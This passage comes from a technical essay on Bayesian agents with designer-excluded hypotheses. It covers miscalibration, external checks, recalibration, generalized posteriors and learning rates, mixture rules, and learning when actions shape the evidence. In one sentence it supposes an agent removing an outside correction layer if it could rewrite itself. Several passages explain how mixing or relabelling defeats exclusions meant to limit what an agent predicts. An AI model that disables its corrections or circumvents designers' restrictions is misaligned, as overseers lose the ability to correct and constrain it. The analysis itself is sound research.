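Agents also state their uncertainty as ranges. A 90% credible interval is a range that, according to the agent's current weights, has a 90% chance of containing some quantity. Stan's *Bayes is calibrated by construction*, a page in the guide to a widely used statistics program, explains that such intervals contain the true value 90% of the time if that value is a random draw from the agent's own prior and the data come from the agent's own model. An exclusion can break either condition.

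Suppose an agent estimates the mean of measurements with normally distributed noise. Its designers permit only a noise variance of 1, but the true variance is 4. Nachman and Thaler (2026) work through this kind of error in *The Well-Tempered Likelihood*. With a nearly flat prior on the mean and 100 observations, the agent's estimate is the sample average, and its 95% interval extends 1.96 × 1/√100, or 0.196, to each side. But the sample average has a standard deviation of 2/√100, or 0.2. The interval therefore covers the true mean only when the average lands within 0.98 standard deviations of it, about 67% of the time.

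More data doesn't improve coverage. After 10,000 observations, the interval width and the typical error are both a tenth as large, so coverage is still 67%. The agent's 95% intervals for the next measurement also contain that measurement about 67% of the time. If the true variance had been below 1, the intervals would have been too wide.

The general formula is called the sandwich variance. *Robust Standard Errors for Bayesian Posterior Functionals via the Infinitesimal Jackknife* (2026) states it as

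true variance of the estimate ≈ H⁻¹ J H⁻¹

H is the expected curvature of the log-likelihood, or how sharply the log probability of the data falls as the assumed mean moves away from its best value. J is the variance of the log-likelihood's slope across samples. If the model is correct, J equals H and the formula reduces to H⁻¹. In the example, H is 100 and J is 400, so the true variance is 400/100², or 0.04. According to Jewson, a misspecified agent's beliefs usually approach a bell curve centred on the best permitted hypothesis, but with variance H⁻¹, which is 0.01 here.

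An analyst can correct the interval for the mean without permitting any new hypothesis, by estimating J from the scatter in the data and doubling the interval's width. A learning rate of 1/4 would also double the width here. The forecast for the next measurement still uses a noise variance of 1 and has to be corrected separately.

The sandwich formula corrects an interval's width but not its centre. Suppose the designers' exclusions shift the best permitted mean by 0.1. With 100 observations, sandwich intervals still cover the truth about 92% of the time, because 0.1 is small beside their half-width of 0.39. With 10,000 observations, they cover it about one time in a thousand. As Nachman and Thaler put it, such intervals go on shrinking towards the wrong value. In the extreme case, the designers have barred the true value itself. An interval made up only of permitted values cannot contain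 it, so coverage is zero at every sample size.

Particle physicists like Nachman and Thaler often can't add parameters to a poor model because a large simulation fixes its form. Designers who exclude a hypothesis choose a similar restriction. Nachman and Thaler divide the usual test statistic by a measure of how badly the best-fitting model fits. When the model is wrong, both numbers grow with the amount of data, so the interval stops narrowing at some minimum width. This seems a sensible safeguard against a shifted estimate, but it is too cautious in the example with the wrong variance, where the sample average keeps improving.

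Some newer methods do not use a prior on the unknown quantity. In predictive Bayesian inference, the analyst supplies only a rule for forecasting future data, simulates many futures and computes the quantity in each. Frazier and Wang (2026) find in *Concentration and Calibration in Predictive Bayesian Inference* that the resulting intervals can have coverage arbitrarily close to zero, even in very simple examples, when the forecasting rule misses relevant features of the data. An exclusion built into the rule therefore does the same kind of harm to coverage as one built into a prior.

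### Why the agent feels sure of its calibration

An agent that is forbidden certain hypotheses will not suspect that it is miscalibrated. Dawid proved in 1982 that a Bayesian forecaster is certain of being calibrated in the long run. A critic can test the forecaster's daily rain forecasts on selected days, using any selection rule that relies only on what the forecaster knows before the day's weather, such as "odd-numbered days", "days after rain" or "days with a forecast near 30%". The forecaster assigns probability one to the claim that, if the rule selects infinitely many days, the difference between the average forecast and the frequency of rain on those days will shrink to zero.

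The proof treats each day's error, the outcome minus the forecast, as the result of a fair bet, because its expected value under the forecaster's own probabilities is zero given everything known so far. It then divides the error on the nth selected day by n and sums the results. Each error has a variance of at most 1/4, so the variance of the running total never exceeds π²/24. A running total of fair bets with bounded variance converges with probability one, and a standard lemma then implies that the average error goes to zero.

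Every probability in this argument is the forecaster's own. The coin agent with only two hypotheses is certain that the long-run frequency of heads will be 50% or 80%, so it expects to be calibrated either way. The frequency will actually settle at 70%, an outcome to which the agent gives probability zero.

Under the mixture bound, if the true hypothesis P has prior weight w, the agent's probability for any event is at least w × P(event). When w is positive, any event to which the agent gives probability zero, including its own lasting miscalibration, therefore has true probability zero. When w is zero, the lower bound is also zero, so the theorem no longer rules out lasting miscalibration.

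Dawid pointed out a strange consequence of this. Suppose a forecaster announces a median for each day's temperature, and 80% of the temperatures have turned out higher. A coherent forecaster, one whose probabilities obey the usual laws, must still give each new day's temperature an even chance of exceeding its median. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A subjectivist view of calibration*, note that a Bayesian is guaranteed to expect such calibration only if they know the outcomes of all earlier events when they make each new forecast.

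A richer class of hypotheses does not remove the problem entirely. Oakes (1985) showed that any prior can be made miscalibrated by letting it rain, whenever the forecast is *a*, with a different probability that depends on *a*. *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (Belot 2013) uses a simpler adversary, which makes it snow exactly when the forecast is below 50%, and proves that every forecasting system is miscalibrated on "typical" sequences, in a topological sense. Ordinary weather doesn't respond to forecasts, and Belot grants that a pragmatic statistician has no special problem here, but no prior can guarantee calibration.

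The statistician Joseph Kadane defended the Bayesian in a comment printed with Dawid's paper. He thought it reasonable to be sure of learning everything learnable in the infinitely far future, provided that one's prior covered every possible discovery and how one would respond to it. He added that no human could write down such a prior. His argument gives little support to an agent with an exclusion, because its designers have deliberately left a possibility out of its prior.

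Dawid concluded that people should treat their own probabilities as tentatively as those of an outside forecasting system. He thought the dilemma was harmless for constructed systems, such as a program for medical diagnosis, because their users would modify or discard them when the predictions clearly failed, but this assumes that someone is checking the predictions.

### Checks from outside

Bayes' rule only moves probability among the permitted hypotheses, so the coin agent stays 100% confident that one of them is true, even after 70 heads in 100 flips.

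Gelman and Shalizi object to adding a "none of the above" hypothesis because it needs a definite probability for the data, and the choice of that probability can have large effects on the results. For the coin, suppose the extra hypothesis treats every bias from 0 to 1 as equally likely and starts with the same probability as the 80% hypothesis. After 100 flips with 70 heads, it is favored by only about two to one. After 1,000 flips with 700 heads, it is favored by about 60 billion to one and forecasts a 70% chance of heads, so the agent has noticed the problem by adopting the hypothesis that the designers wanted to forbid.

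Gelman and Shalizi recommend a check that is separate from the agent's updating. In a posterior predictive check, the analyst uses the fitted model to simulate many data sets like the real one and looks for features of the real data that the simulations rarely reproduce. A coin with an 80% chance of heads gives 80 heads in 100 flips on average, with a standard deviation of 4. The observed 70 heads is 2.5 standard deviations too low, and a count that low or lower occurs about 1% of the time. This gives the analyst a reason to doubt the model, even with no replacement in mind.

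Such checks detect only the kinds of error they test for. In the variance example, the average squared error over 100 observations would be about 4 instead of 1, which is about 21 standard deviations too high. In the rain example, the two kinds of day come in random order, so the record of rain alone looks like flips of a fair coin, and no test on that record can reveal the exclusion. A test that includes the barometer reveals it quickly. On 50 days after a falling barometer, the agent expects 25 days of rain, but about 45 will be wet, which is more than five standard deviations too many. An ordinary modeller may never think to include the barometer in a test, but designers who barred it know to do so.

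The designers also know that the check will keep failing, so they could overlook a failure caused by a new fault. If the barred hypothesis is safe to compute, they can run the same check on it separately. They would then notice that a coin coming up heads 60% of the time is a problem the exclusion doesn't explain.

Analysts often fit and test a model on the same data, which makes the model look better than it is. Tesso and Vehtari (2026), in *LOO-PIT predictive model checking*, review ways to avoid this. The analyst can set some data aside for testing, test each forecast on the next observation, or leave out one observation at a time and predict it from the rest. In each case, the analyst can record the probability that the forecast gave to a value at or below the observed one. For a well-calibrated agent, these probabilities should be spread almost evenly between 0 and 1. In the variance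 example, about 33% of them would fall in the outermost 5% of the range. Leaving out one observation at a time makes the results depend on one another, so standard tests miss more faults than they should. Tesso and Vehtari propose tests that account for this dependence.

### Relabelling the forecasts

Once a check finds miscalibration, a separate program can correct the agent's stated probabilities. If the agent says 80% for events that happen 70% of the time, the program can replace each "80%" with "70%". In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart show that replacing every forecast in hindsight with the observed frequency lowers the Brier score by exactly the calibration error. For the coin, the score falls from 0.22 to 0.21. Without hindsight, the program can replace each forecast with the frequency of the event on earlier occasions when the agent made that forecast. Foster and Hart prove that this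 simple rule achieves the same improvement in the long run for any sequence of outcomes, even one chosen by an adversary.

A Bayesian agent wouldn't make this correction itself. According to *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024), observed miscalibration may give a Bayesian information about the sequence, but it can never be a reason to change the method of inference. Dawid similarly concluded that a forecaster who recalibrates sequential forecasts is incoherent. The correction has to come from a separate layer. The coin agent, sure of its 80%, would expect that layer to make its forecasts worse, and might remove it if it could rewrite itself.

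Relabelling the coin's forecasts also undoes the exclusion in practice, because the combined system outputs 70%, just as it would if the designers had permitted the 0.7 hypothesis. A table of past frequencies, like the household program's rule about the evening lights, is harmless if the designers objected only to the model itself, but not if they wanted to keep a certain fact out of the system's output.

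Relabelling doesn't help the rain agent, because its single forecast of 50% is already calibrated. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado state more generally that recalibration can remove calibration error but cannot recover distinctions that the original forecasts lost. Keeping separate tables for falling and rising barometers would replace 50% with 90% and 10%, but it would also reintroduce the forbidden distinction. The same difficulty arises for medical risk models that must leave out race but be calibrated within each racial group.

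A forecaster can be calibrated without a model of the weather. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) treats forecasting as a game against Nature. Nature can always keep a forecaster who doesn't randomize from being calibrated, as Belot's snow adversary does. But a forecaster who randomizes can make the announced probabilities match the observed frequencies as closely as desired, whatever sequence Nature picks in advance.

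One way to do this is to choose at random between two neighbouring percentages, where it has so far rained more often than forecast on days given the lower one and less often than forecast on days given the higher one. As long as the weather doesn't depend on which percentage is drawn, suitable odds make the expected errors roughly cancel whether or not it rains.

In the rain example, a procedure of this kind that ignored the barometer would have a Brier score of at least about 0.25, no better than that of the agent with the exclusion. Its calibration would be excellent, even though it used no knowledge of how weather works. Foster and Hart therefore recommend judging experts by the Brier score rather than by calibration alone. The same advice applies to designers who want to know how much an exclusion has worsened an agent's predictions.

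## Theorems on updating rules made for wrong models

Relabelling corrects forecasts after the agent has made them. Statisticians have also tried to change the updating rule so that the agent does better when none of its hypotheses is true. The coin agent is a good test of such rules because its coin lands heads 70% of the time, and a mixture of the only two biases it may use, 0.5 and 0.8, would have given it the right forecast all along.

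### Bayes' rule as an optimization

The usual arguments for Bayes' rule assume that one of the hypotheses is true, which is no help to an agent whose designers have barred the true one. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, offer a justification that does without this assumption. They treat the choice of new weights as a decision. If π stands for the prior weights, the agent chooses the weights ν that minimize

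(loss of each hypothesis on the data, averaged using ν) + KL(ν, π)

The first term measures fit to the data. The second, the KL divergence of the new weights from the old, penalizes moving away from the prior.

Suppose seven of the first ten flips are heads. The 0.8 hypothesis has a total log loss of 6.39 nats and the 0.5 hypothesis 6.93. If the agent keeps its even weights, the fit is 6.66 and the penalty is zero. If it puts everything on 0.8, the fit improves to 6.39, but the penalty is ln 2, or 0.69, for a total of 7.08. The lowest possible total is 6.62, with 63% of the weight on 0.8, which is the weight Bayes' rule gives.

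The general proof is short. The two terms combine into

Σ ν(h) × ln[ν(h) / (π(h) × e^(−loss of h))]

With log loss, e^(−loss) is the likelihood, so the denominator is the Bayesian weight of h before rescaling. The sum is therefore the KL divergence of ν from the Bayesian weights, plus a constant that doesn't depend on ν, and it is smallest when ν matches those weights. Bissiri and colleagues also prove that the penalty must be the KL divergence if the agent is to be coherent, meaning it reaches the same weights whether it takes in the data all at once or piece by piece.

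The same divergence appears in an older argument by Arnold Zellner, who compared the information going into an updating rule with the information coming out. As Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif (2026) restate it in *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules*, every rule loses information equal to its divergence from the Bayesian weights, so only Bayes' rule loses none. They object that this result depends on how one measures information, and that weights concentrated closer to the truth would still count as losing information. The coin example supports their objection. After 100 flips with 70 heads, the Bayesian weights lose nothing by Zellner's measure but forecast heads at 79.9%, whereas weights of two to one in favour of 0.8 would lose about 1.2 nats and forecast 70%.

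The optimization also shows why Bayes' rule drops mixtures that predict well. The first term, which measures fit, averages the losses of the separate hypotheses instead of scoring their averaged forecast, so it doesn't reward a mixture for predicting better than its parts. This term grows with every flip, while the penalty in the coin case never exceeds 0.69 nats, so the best single hypothesis eventually gets all the weight. Any rule of this form keeps an excluded hypothesis at zero weight, because the penalty is infinite for giving weight to a hypothesis with a prior of zero.

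### Changing the loss

The derivation does not require log loss. With another loss, the new weights are proportional to the prior times e^(−loss), and statisticians call the result a Gibbs posterior. For example, if the loss is the distance |θ − x| between a candidate value θ and an observation x, the agent learns about the median without modeling how the data are distributed.

Designers can use this freedom to limit the influence that rare events have under log loss. Jewson reviews several losses that do this, including some that still identify the true hypothesis when it is permitted, though less efficiently. If designers have barred the hypothesis that explained certain rare events, such a loss keeps the agent's substitute hypothesis accurate about ordinary events. But the agent will go on predicting the rare events badly, so the loss could be a poor choice if those are the events that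 matter.

*A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (Wu and Martin, 2020) gives a medical example of how much the choice of loss can matter. The task is to estimate the smallest improvement on a diagnostic scale that patients notice as feeling better. The standard approach fits a logistic curve to patients' reports and takes the point where half of them feel better. In the simulations the true curve had a different shape, and when the difference was large, intervals from the logistic model covered the true threshold far too rarely. Every method they tried for slowing the learning failed to fix this, because it widened the intervals but left them in the wrong place. Wu and Martin then replaced the logistic model with a loss that counts the patients a proposed threshold misclassifies. This moved the intervals, and with the loss's scale set to give the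 right coverage, they covered the true threshold 95% of the time at every sample size.

The loss still needs a scale, because doubling it makes the agent more confident without changing which hypothesis has the lowest loss. Log loss has a natural scale if the model is right, because probabilities must sum to one, but a count of misplaced patients has none. The learning rate, w, sets the scale by multiplying the loss. For log loss, this is the same as raising the likelihood to the power w.

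### Choosing the learning rate

The agent in the earlier example assumes a noise variance of 1 when the true variance is 4, so its 95% intervals for the mean, based on 100 measurements, cover the mean only 67% of the time. With a nearly flat prior and a rate of w, its posterior variance for the mean is 1/(100w). Lowering w from 1 to 1/4 therefore doubles the intervals' width, which restores 95% coverage. In this example, the right rate is always the assumed variance divided by the true one.

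The agent doesn't know the true variance, and it cannot learn the rate as it would any other unknown. Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif show why in a related theory, which replaces probabilities with degrees of possibility scaled so that the highest is always 1. In that theory, choosing the rate that makes the data look most plausible always leads to the smallest available rate, because an agent that ignores its data is never surprised by them. They write that "one cannot learn how well one knows something". The rate must therefore be chosen to meet an external goal, and methods differ mainly in which goal they use.

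One goal is for a single observation to carry as much information as the prior. Bissiri and colleagues suggest choosing the scale that makes the expected loss from the observation equal the expected loss from the prior. For squared distance, the scale is 1/(2 × 4), or 1/8, where 4 is the variance estimated from the data. Log loss under the agent's model is half the squared distance, so a scale of 1/8 on squared distance is equivalent to a learning rate of 1/4 on log loss, as required.

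Holmes and Walker match information differently. They choose the rate so that the agent expects to learn as much from the real data as an ordinary Bayesian would if the best permitted hypothesis were true. In the Gaussian example, their formula gives a rate of the square root of (1 + c)/(4 + c), where c is larger for priors that are more spread out or farther off centre. The rate is never below 1/2, so coverage can't exceed about 83%. With a broad prior, coverage stays close to the original 67%.

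Other methods use the bootstrap, which imitates fresh samples by redrawing or reweighting the existing observations. Lyddon and colleagues match the agent's uncertainty to the scatter of estimates across these artificial samples, and in the Gaussian example their formula also gives 1/4. Syring and Martin target coverage directly. They compute the agent's intervals on many artificial samples and adjust the rate until 95% of the intervals contain the estimate from the original data.

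Wu and Martin compared these methods, along with SafeBayes, which chooses the rate by how well the agent would have predicted its own data in sequence. In 1,000 simulated data sets for each Gaussian setting, the bootstrap methods kept 95% coverage however wrong the assumed variance was, while Holmes and Walker's method and SafeBayes fell well below it as the error grew. In regressions where the noise varied sharply with one of the predictors, only Syring and Martin's method kept the right coverage in the severe cases. This is unsurprising, since it is the only one of the four designed for coverage, though Wu and Martin note that it had no formal proof.

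It is also slow, because it refits the model for every artificial sample and every candidate rate. *Fast Calibration of Generalized Posteriors via Dirichlet Reweighting* (Sugasawa, 2026) avoids most of the refitting. Its method gives the observations random weights and reweights one set of simulated parameter values to match, running a new simulation only when too few of the old values remain useful. Sugasawa reports similar coverage with a small fraction of the computation, but gives a heuristic justification rather than a guarantee.

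With several unknowns, Sugasawa's method is designed to give the right coverage on average across them, so coverage can be too low for some and too high for others. Suppose the agent estimates two means and has the wrong variance for only the first, which needs a rate of 1/4, while the second needs a rate of 1. A shared rate of about 0.35 gives 95% coverage on average, but 90% for the first mean and 99.9% for the second. More generally, Jewson points out that a single rate usually can't correct the uncertainty about every parameter.

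Tamano and Tomo (2025), in *Location-Scale Calibration for Generalized Posteriors*, avoid this by not adjusting the rate. They draw parameter values from the agent's weights and stretch or shrink them around their centre, by a different amount in each direction, until their spread matches the sandwich variance. In the Gaussian example, the scaling factor is 2 at w = 1 and 1 at w = 1/4. They prove that the resulting intervals have the right coverage in large samples whatever the rate. This seems to make much of the work on choosing rates unnecessary for large samples with well-behaved losses. As with any sandwich correction, though, the coverage is for the best permitted value, which an exclusion may have shifted away from the truth.

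### Forecasting the next observation

The same learning rate barely improves forecasts. The Gaussian agent's forecast for its next measurement combines the assumed noise variance of 1 with its uncertainty about the mean. Lowering w from 1 to 1/4 raises the total variance only from 1.01 to 1.04, when it should be about 4.04, so coverage of the next measurement rises only from 67% to 68%. With 10,000 measurements the improvement nearly disappears, because the uncertainty about the mean is tiny at either rate.

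McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, prove that this happens very generally. As long as the agent's weights concentrate around one hypothesis as data accumulate, its forecasts at every rate within a fixed positive range converge on those of the best-fitting hypothesis, even if that hypothesis is false. If the hypothesis is miscalibrated, the agent will be too, at any of these rates. Searching for the rate that predicts best is then a poorly defined problem. When they used cross-validation to pick a rate on small Gaussian samples, they mostly got either zero, which ignores the data, or infinity, which keeps only the best-fitting hypothesis.

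The result also covers rates that fall towards zero, provided that the rate times the number of observations still grows without limit. To get the right variance for the next measurement, the Gaussian agent would need a rate of about 1/(3n), where n is the number of measurements, which just fails this condition. At that rate, the agent's uncertainty about the mean would never shrink, and its 95% interval would still extend 3.4 to each side after a million measurements.

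In small samples the rate can matter. After 100 flips with 70 heads, a coin agent with w = 1/4 has odds of only 3.9 to 1 in favour of 0.8 and forecasts 73.8%, much better than the ordinary agent's 79.9%. But the lower rate only delays the error. After 400 flips with 280 heads, the agent's odds are 224 to 1 and it also forecasts 79.9%. McLatchie and colleagues also warn against relying on the single best fit when data are scarce. If the coin agent could use any bias and its first three flips were tails, as would happen in 2.7% of runs, the best-fitting chance of heads would be zero. With any finite rate and a prior that allows for heads, the agent would forecast a chance above zero.

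Wu and Martin (2021), in *Calibrating generalized predictive distributions*, leave the agent's weights as Bayes' rule gives them and apply the power to the forecast instead. They raise each hypothesis's probability for the next observation to a power, then average and rescale. They use a bootstrap to choose the power that makes the coverage of the next observation right. They were motivated by insurance, where a simple model may badly underestimate the chance of a very large claim. In the Gaussian example, raising a bell curve of variance 1 to the power 1/4 and rescaling it gives a bell curve of variance 4, which increases coverage to about 95%.

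For the coin, a power of 0.61 changes the forecast from 80% to 70%. The agent still puts nearly all its weight on the 0.8 hypothesis, but its forecast no longer matches that hypothesis. Like relabelling, this restores the barred forecast while the hypothesis itself stays barred.

### Scoring the mixture itself

A more direct remedy is to choose weights by how well their mixture predicts. Stacking, the method named in the title of Yao and colleagues' paper, does this for a list of models. It predicts each observation from models fitted to the others, then finds the weights whose combined forecasts have the lowest total loss. The two coin hypotheses have no parameters to fit, so stacking picks the weights that would have done best on past flips. With 70 heads in 100, the weights are 2/3 on 0.8 and 1/3 on 0.5, which gives a forecast of exactly 70%. Stacking uses no prior, so after three heads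 in a row it would put all its weight on 0.8.

McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, keep the prior. They take the optimization behind Bayes' rule and change only its first term, from the average loss of the hypotheses to the loss of the averaged forecast:

(log loss of the mixture under ν) + KL(ν, π)

Here are the forecasts for heads under three rules when exactly 70% of the flips so far have been heads:

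| Rule | 10 flips | 100 flips | 400 flips | 1,000 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bayes | 69.0% | 79.9% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Learning rate of 1/4 | 66.0% | 73.8% | 79.9% | 80.0% |
| Predictively oriented | 67.5% | 69.6% | 69.9% | 70.0% |

The ordinary agent actually reaches the ideal weights after about 13 flips, then moves past them.

In the Gaussian example, the best weights for the mean follow a bell curve of variance 3. Each permitted hypothesis adds noise of variance 1, so the mixture has the correct variance of 4. A learning rate of 1/(3n) also gives the weights a variance of 3, but here the agent finds that variance by optimizing its forecasts.

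McLatchie and colleagues prove that their rule converges to the best available mixture, under conditions that include independent observations. If some mixture equals the truth, the rule's forecasts converge to the truth and become calibrated. If the best mixture predicts better than any individual hypothesis but does not equal the truth, the rule predicts strictly better than the corresponding Gibbs posterior in the long run, though calibration generally fails. If the true hypothesis is permitted, the rule may predict slightly worse than ordinary updating, by an amount that shrinks to zero.

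They also tested the new rule on about 78,000 galaxies and quasars, predicting each one's redshift (the stretching of its light, which indicates distance) from its brightness in several colours. The ordinary Bayesian model couldn't produce the long tail of high redshifts, and its intervals with stated coverage above 90% were too narrow. The new rule's intervals had far better coverage, even though no mixture was likely to match the data exactly.

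Mixing is limited because an average of 0.5 and 0.8 always lies between them. If the coin's true bias were 0.9, the best mixture would be the 0.8 hypothesis alone, with a permanent loss of 0.037 nats per flip. Averaging bell curves of variance 1 can only add variance. If the true variance were 0.25, the agent's best option would be to put all its weight on one mean, and its 95% intervals for the next measurement would cover about 99.99% of the time. In these cases the rule ends up making the same forecasts as ordinary Bayes. Raising forecasts to a power can produce forecasts that mixing can't, since a power of about 1.6 turns 80% into 90%, and a power of 4 reduces a variance of 1 to 0.25.

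The predictively oriented rule also isn't coherent in Bissiri and colleagues' sense, because the agent can't compute its new weights from its old weights and the latest observation alone and has to go back to all the data. The weights usually have no explicit formula, so McLatchie and colleagues approximate them with a set of interacting parameter values. They consider this method computationally demanding and, in simple versions, infeasible for problems with many parameters.

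The weights also no longer measure uncertainty about the mean. After a million measurements, the ordinary Gaussian agent has narrowed the mean down to a few thousandths, but the new rule still spreads its weights several units to either side because they describe the scatter of the data. Someone who wants to know the mean has to estimate it separately.

### Updating in small steps

A much cheaper rule can find the same mixture. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, study an agent that moves only part of the way towards the Bayesian answer:

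new weights = (1 − γ) × old weights + γ × Bayesian update of the old weights

With γ = 1/10, a first head moves the coin agent's weight on 0.8 from 50% to 51.2% instead of 61.5%. The step size γ has to shrink over time, but slowly enough that the agent never stops learning, as steps of 1/n do. Bervoets and colleagues prove in their 2025 version that the agent's forecasts converge to the best mixture of its hypotheses when there are finitely many hypotheses and outcomes, and every outcome is possible under every hypothesis. If some mixture equals the truth, the forecasts converge to the truth.

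To see why, suppose the weight on 0.8 in the coin example is 2/3. A head would raise the Bayesian weight to 0.762 and a tail would lower it to 0.444. Heads come up 70% of the time, so the average is exactly 2/3 and the weight has no tendency to rise or fall. From any other mixture of the two hypotheses, the average update moves the weight towards 2/3. With small steps, the randomness of individual flips cancels out, leaving only this average movement.

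An ordinary Bayesian's weights are pushed in the same direction on average, but each update is applied in full, and the updates multiply. Seven heads and three tails multiply the odds for 0.8 by 1.72, and the odds keep growing without limit. A small learning rate, meaning a small power on the likelihood, slows this growth but doesn't reverse it. Bervoets and colleagues point out that underreacting to evidence is therefore not enough. The result depends on whether the agent shrinks the change in its weights or the power on the likelihood.

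If γ stays constant, the weights keep fluctuating around the best mixture, staying closer to it when the steps are smaller. The rule also lacks coherence, since a head followed by a tail leaves slightly different weights from a tail followed by a head. And it can be worse at identifying the right hypothesis. In one of the paper's examples, a signal appears two thirds of the time in the true state, but the agent believes it appears 90% of the time in that state and 10% of the time in the other. An ordinary Bayesian becomes certain of the true state. The cautious agent settles at a probability of 17/24, or 71%, because its predictions then match the signal's observed frequency.

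Bervoets and colleagues note that if the weights never settle on one hypothesis, the model must be wrong, provided that no two hypotheses make identical predictions. An auditor can use this to detect a wrong model, but can't conclude that a model is right because its weights do settle. With a coin of bias 0.9, for example, the weights would settle on 0.8 and the agent would appear to have found the truth.

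### When a mixture imitates the excluded hypothesis

A coin agent that forecasts 70% by mixing permitted models complies with a ban on running certain other models, such as those that might create a person. But mixing, like relabelling, defeats a ban meant to limit what the agent can predict, for example about people it might manipulate.

In an example from Bervoets and colleagues, every hypothesis an agent holds treats diet and sleep as unrelated influences on health, when in fact diet also affects sleep. Any pattern of correlation between the two is a mixture of patterns without correlation, so an agent that updates in small steps still learns to predict the combinations of diet and sleep correctly. If designers had forbidden the agent to link diet with sleep, its forecasts would reflect the link even though none of its hypotheses included it.

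Mixtures can also reveal hidden groups. McLatchie and colleagues fitted a single curve relating the chance of success to distance for 5,988 putts by professional golfers. The ordinary Bayesian weights settled on one value for the effect of distance. The predictively oriented weights had two peaks, which the researchers suggest could reflect two groups of golfers, although the model included no groups. If the researchers had left a group out of the model on purpose, the same peaks might have revealed its existence, but they would not have shown which golfers belonged to it.

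This last restriction matters for exclusions based on fairness or privacy. Fixed weights recover the overall pattern but not the differences between cases. For the household program with only the 0.7 and 0.2 rules, the best fixed mixture recovers the 0.09 nats a morning that ordinary Bayes loses by settling on 70%, but not the 0.37 nats of lost resolution.

The restriction disappears if the weights can depend on circumstances. Suppose the program uses the 0.7 rule if the lights went out by nine and the 0.2 rule otherwise. Its rules for the kettle are the same, but its extra loss falls to about 0.08 nats, and anyone who sees its forecasts can tell when the nurse has an early shift. To keep the shifts secret, designers have to restrict both the rules the program can use and what the weights can depend on.

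The designers can also check in advance whether a barred hypothesis is a mixture of permitted ones. The 0.7 coin is such a mixture, though the 0.9 coin is not, so barring 0.7 does little to change the forecasts of a mixture rule. To keep 70% out of the forecasts, the designers could choose ordinary Bayes, because it does not hold on to a mixture. It still forecasts close to 70% briefly near the start, and then loses 0.028 nats per flip.

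## Theorems on decisions when actions shape the evidence

The coin agent believes heads comes up 80% of the time, when the truth is 70%. This error matters only if someone acts on it. Suppose a ticket pays 1 dollar if the coin lands heads. At a price of 75 cents, the agent buys the ticket expecting to gain 5 cents, but loses 5 cents on average. At 60 cents, it rightly buys, though it gains 10 cents on average instead of the 20 it expects. At 85 cents, it rightly declines. The false belief therefore loses money only at prices between 70 and 80 cents, where the decision threshold lies between the truth and the belief.

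If ticket prices are spread evenly between 0 and 1 dollar, one ticket in ten falls in that range, and the average loss over all tickets is half a cent. This average is always half the squared error of the forecast, so halving the error cuts the loss to a quarter. But an agent that always faces a price of 79 cents loses 9 cents on each ticket. Designers who know which decisions an agent will face can therefore estimate the practical loss from an exclusion much better than they could from log loss alone.

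Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, study where to set the threshold for acting when forecasts may be wrong by up to a known amount in an unknown direction. In their example, treatment helps a sick patient 19 times as much as it harms a healthy one, so treating is worthwhile when the risk of illness exceeds 5%. Suppose a patient's forecast risk is 4%, but forecasts can be off by 10 points, so the true risk could be anything from 0 to 14%. If the harm to a healthy patient counts as 1, the expected loss from wrongly withholding treatment could be as high as 1.8, while the expected loss from wrongly treating is at most 1, so a cautious doctor would treat. Designers who exclude a hypothesis often know the direction of the error as well, so they could tell the coin agent to offer 10 cents less than it thinks a ticket is worth.

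Even a good forecast can lead to a bad decision if its user misunderstands where it came from. Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues (2026), in *2-Step Agent*, imagine a doctor whose software predicts that a cancer patient has two months to live. Heavy treatment might help if the software learned from patients who had little treatment, but palliative care is kinder if those patients had the heaviest treatment available. In simulations, one wrong prior belief was enough to make a perfectly rational doctor do worse with the software than without it. A wrong prior is milder than excluding a hypothesis, but the example shows how past actions can shape the evidence behind a forecast.

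### When an agent's choices produce its data

The coin lands the same way whatever the agent buys. In the next example, an agent chooses repeatedly between two actions, A and B, and sees only the result of the one it takes. Each action actually succeeds 60% of the time, but the designers permit only two hypotheses. One, "B is better", gives A a 60% chance of success and B an 80% chance. The other, "A is better", reverses the numbers.

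Each hypothesis assigns too high a success rate to the action it makes attractive. An agent that favours "B is better" takes B. Each success then multiplies the odds for that hypothesis by 1.33, and each failure halves them. With a true success rate of 60%, the log odds fall by an average of 0.105 nats per use. Eventually "A is better" has more weight, so the agent switches to A, and that hypothesis starts to lose weight in the same way. Starting from even odds, the agent switches after two successes followed by a failure, but not after three successes followed by a failure. It keeps switching forever, roughly once every six uses.

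If w is the weight on the favoured hypothesis, the agent expects its chosen action to succeed with probability 0.6 + 0.2w. Since w is at least one half, the agent expects a success rate of at least 70%, and about 74% on average. Over 100 uses, it therefore gets about 14 fewer successes than it expected, a shortfall of more than three standard deviations. An outside check would detect this, but the agent itself only keeps shifting its high expectations from one action to the other.

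The switching does no harm while A and B are equally good. But suppose a success pays 1 dollar and the agent could take a sure 65 cents instead. It always refuses, because it expects at least 70 cents from A or B, and so it loses an average of 5 cents each time. Mixing the two hypotheses helped the coin agent but doesn't help here, because the success rates of A and B add up to 140% in any mixture, while the true rates add up to 120%.

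Hypotheses that are too pessimistic cause the opposite problem. Suppose the only permitted hypotheses about success rates are "A 60%, B 40%" and "A 40%, B 60%", while the true rates are 60% for A and 70% for B. Once the agent clearly favours A, the results from A usually confirm its view, and it may never find out how good B is. If it starts with even odds on the two hypotheses and breaks ties at random, it settles on A in about 32% of runs. Its forecasts for A are then exactly right, so neither log loss nor calibration would show that it is missing ten successes in every hundred attempts. In the other runs it settles on B, the better option, although its forecasts there are 10 points too low. When an agent's actions determine what it observes, forecast accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to the harm done by excluding a hypothesis.

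### Berk-Nash equilibrium

Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, define the resting points of this kind of learning. For a single agent, a strategy gives the probability of taking each action. A strategy is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if some set of weights on the permitted hypotheses meets two conditions:

- Every action that the agent sometimes takes is a best choice according to those weights.
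- Only the hypotheses nearest to the truth have any weight.

The agent's own behaviour determines which hypotheses are nearest. The distance to a hypothesis h is

K(σ, h) = Σ σ(x) × KL(true results of x, results of x under h)

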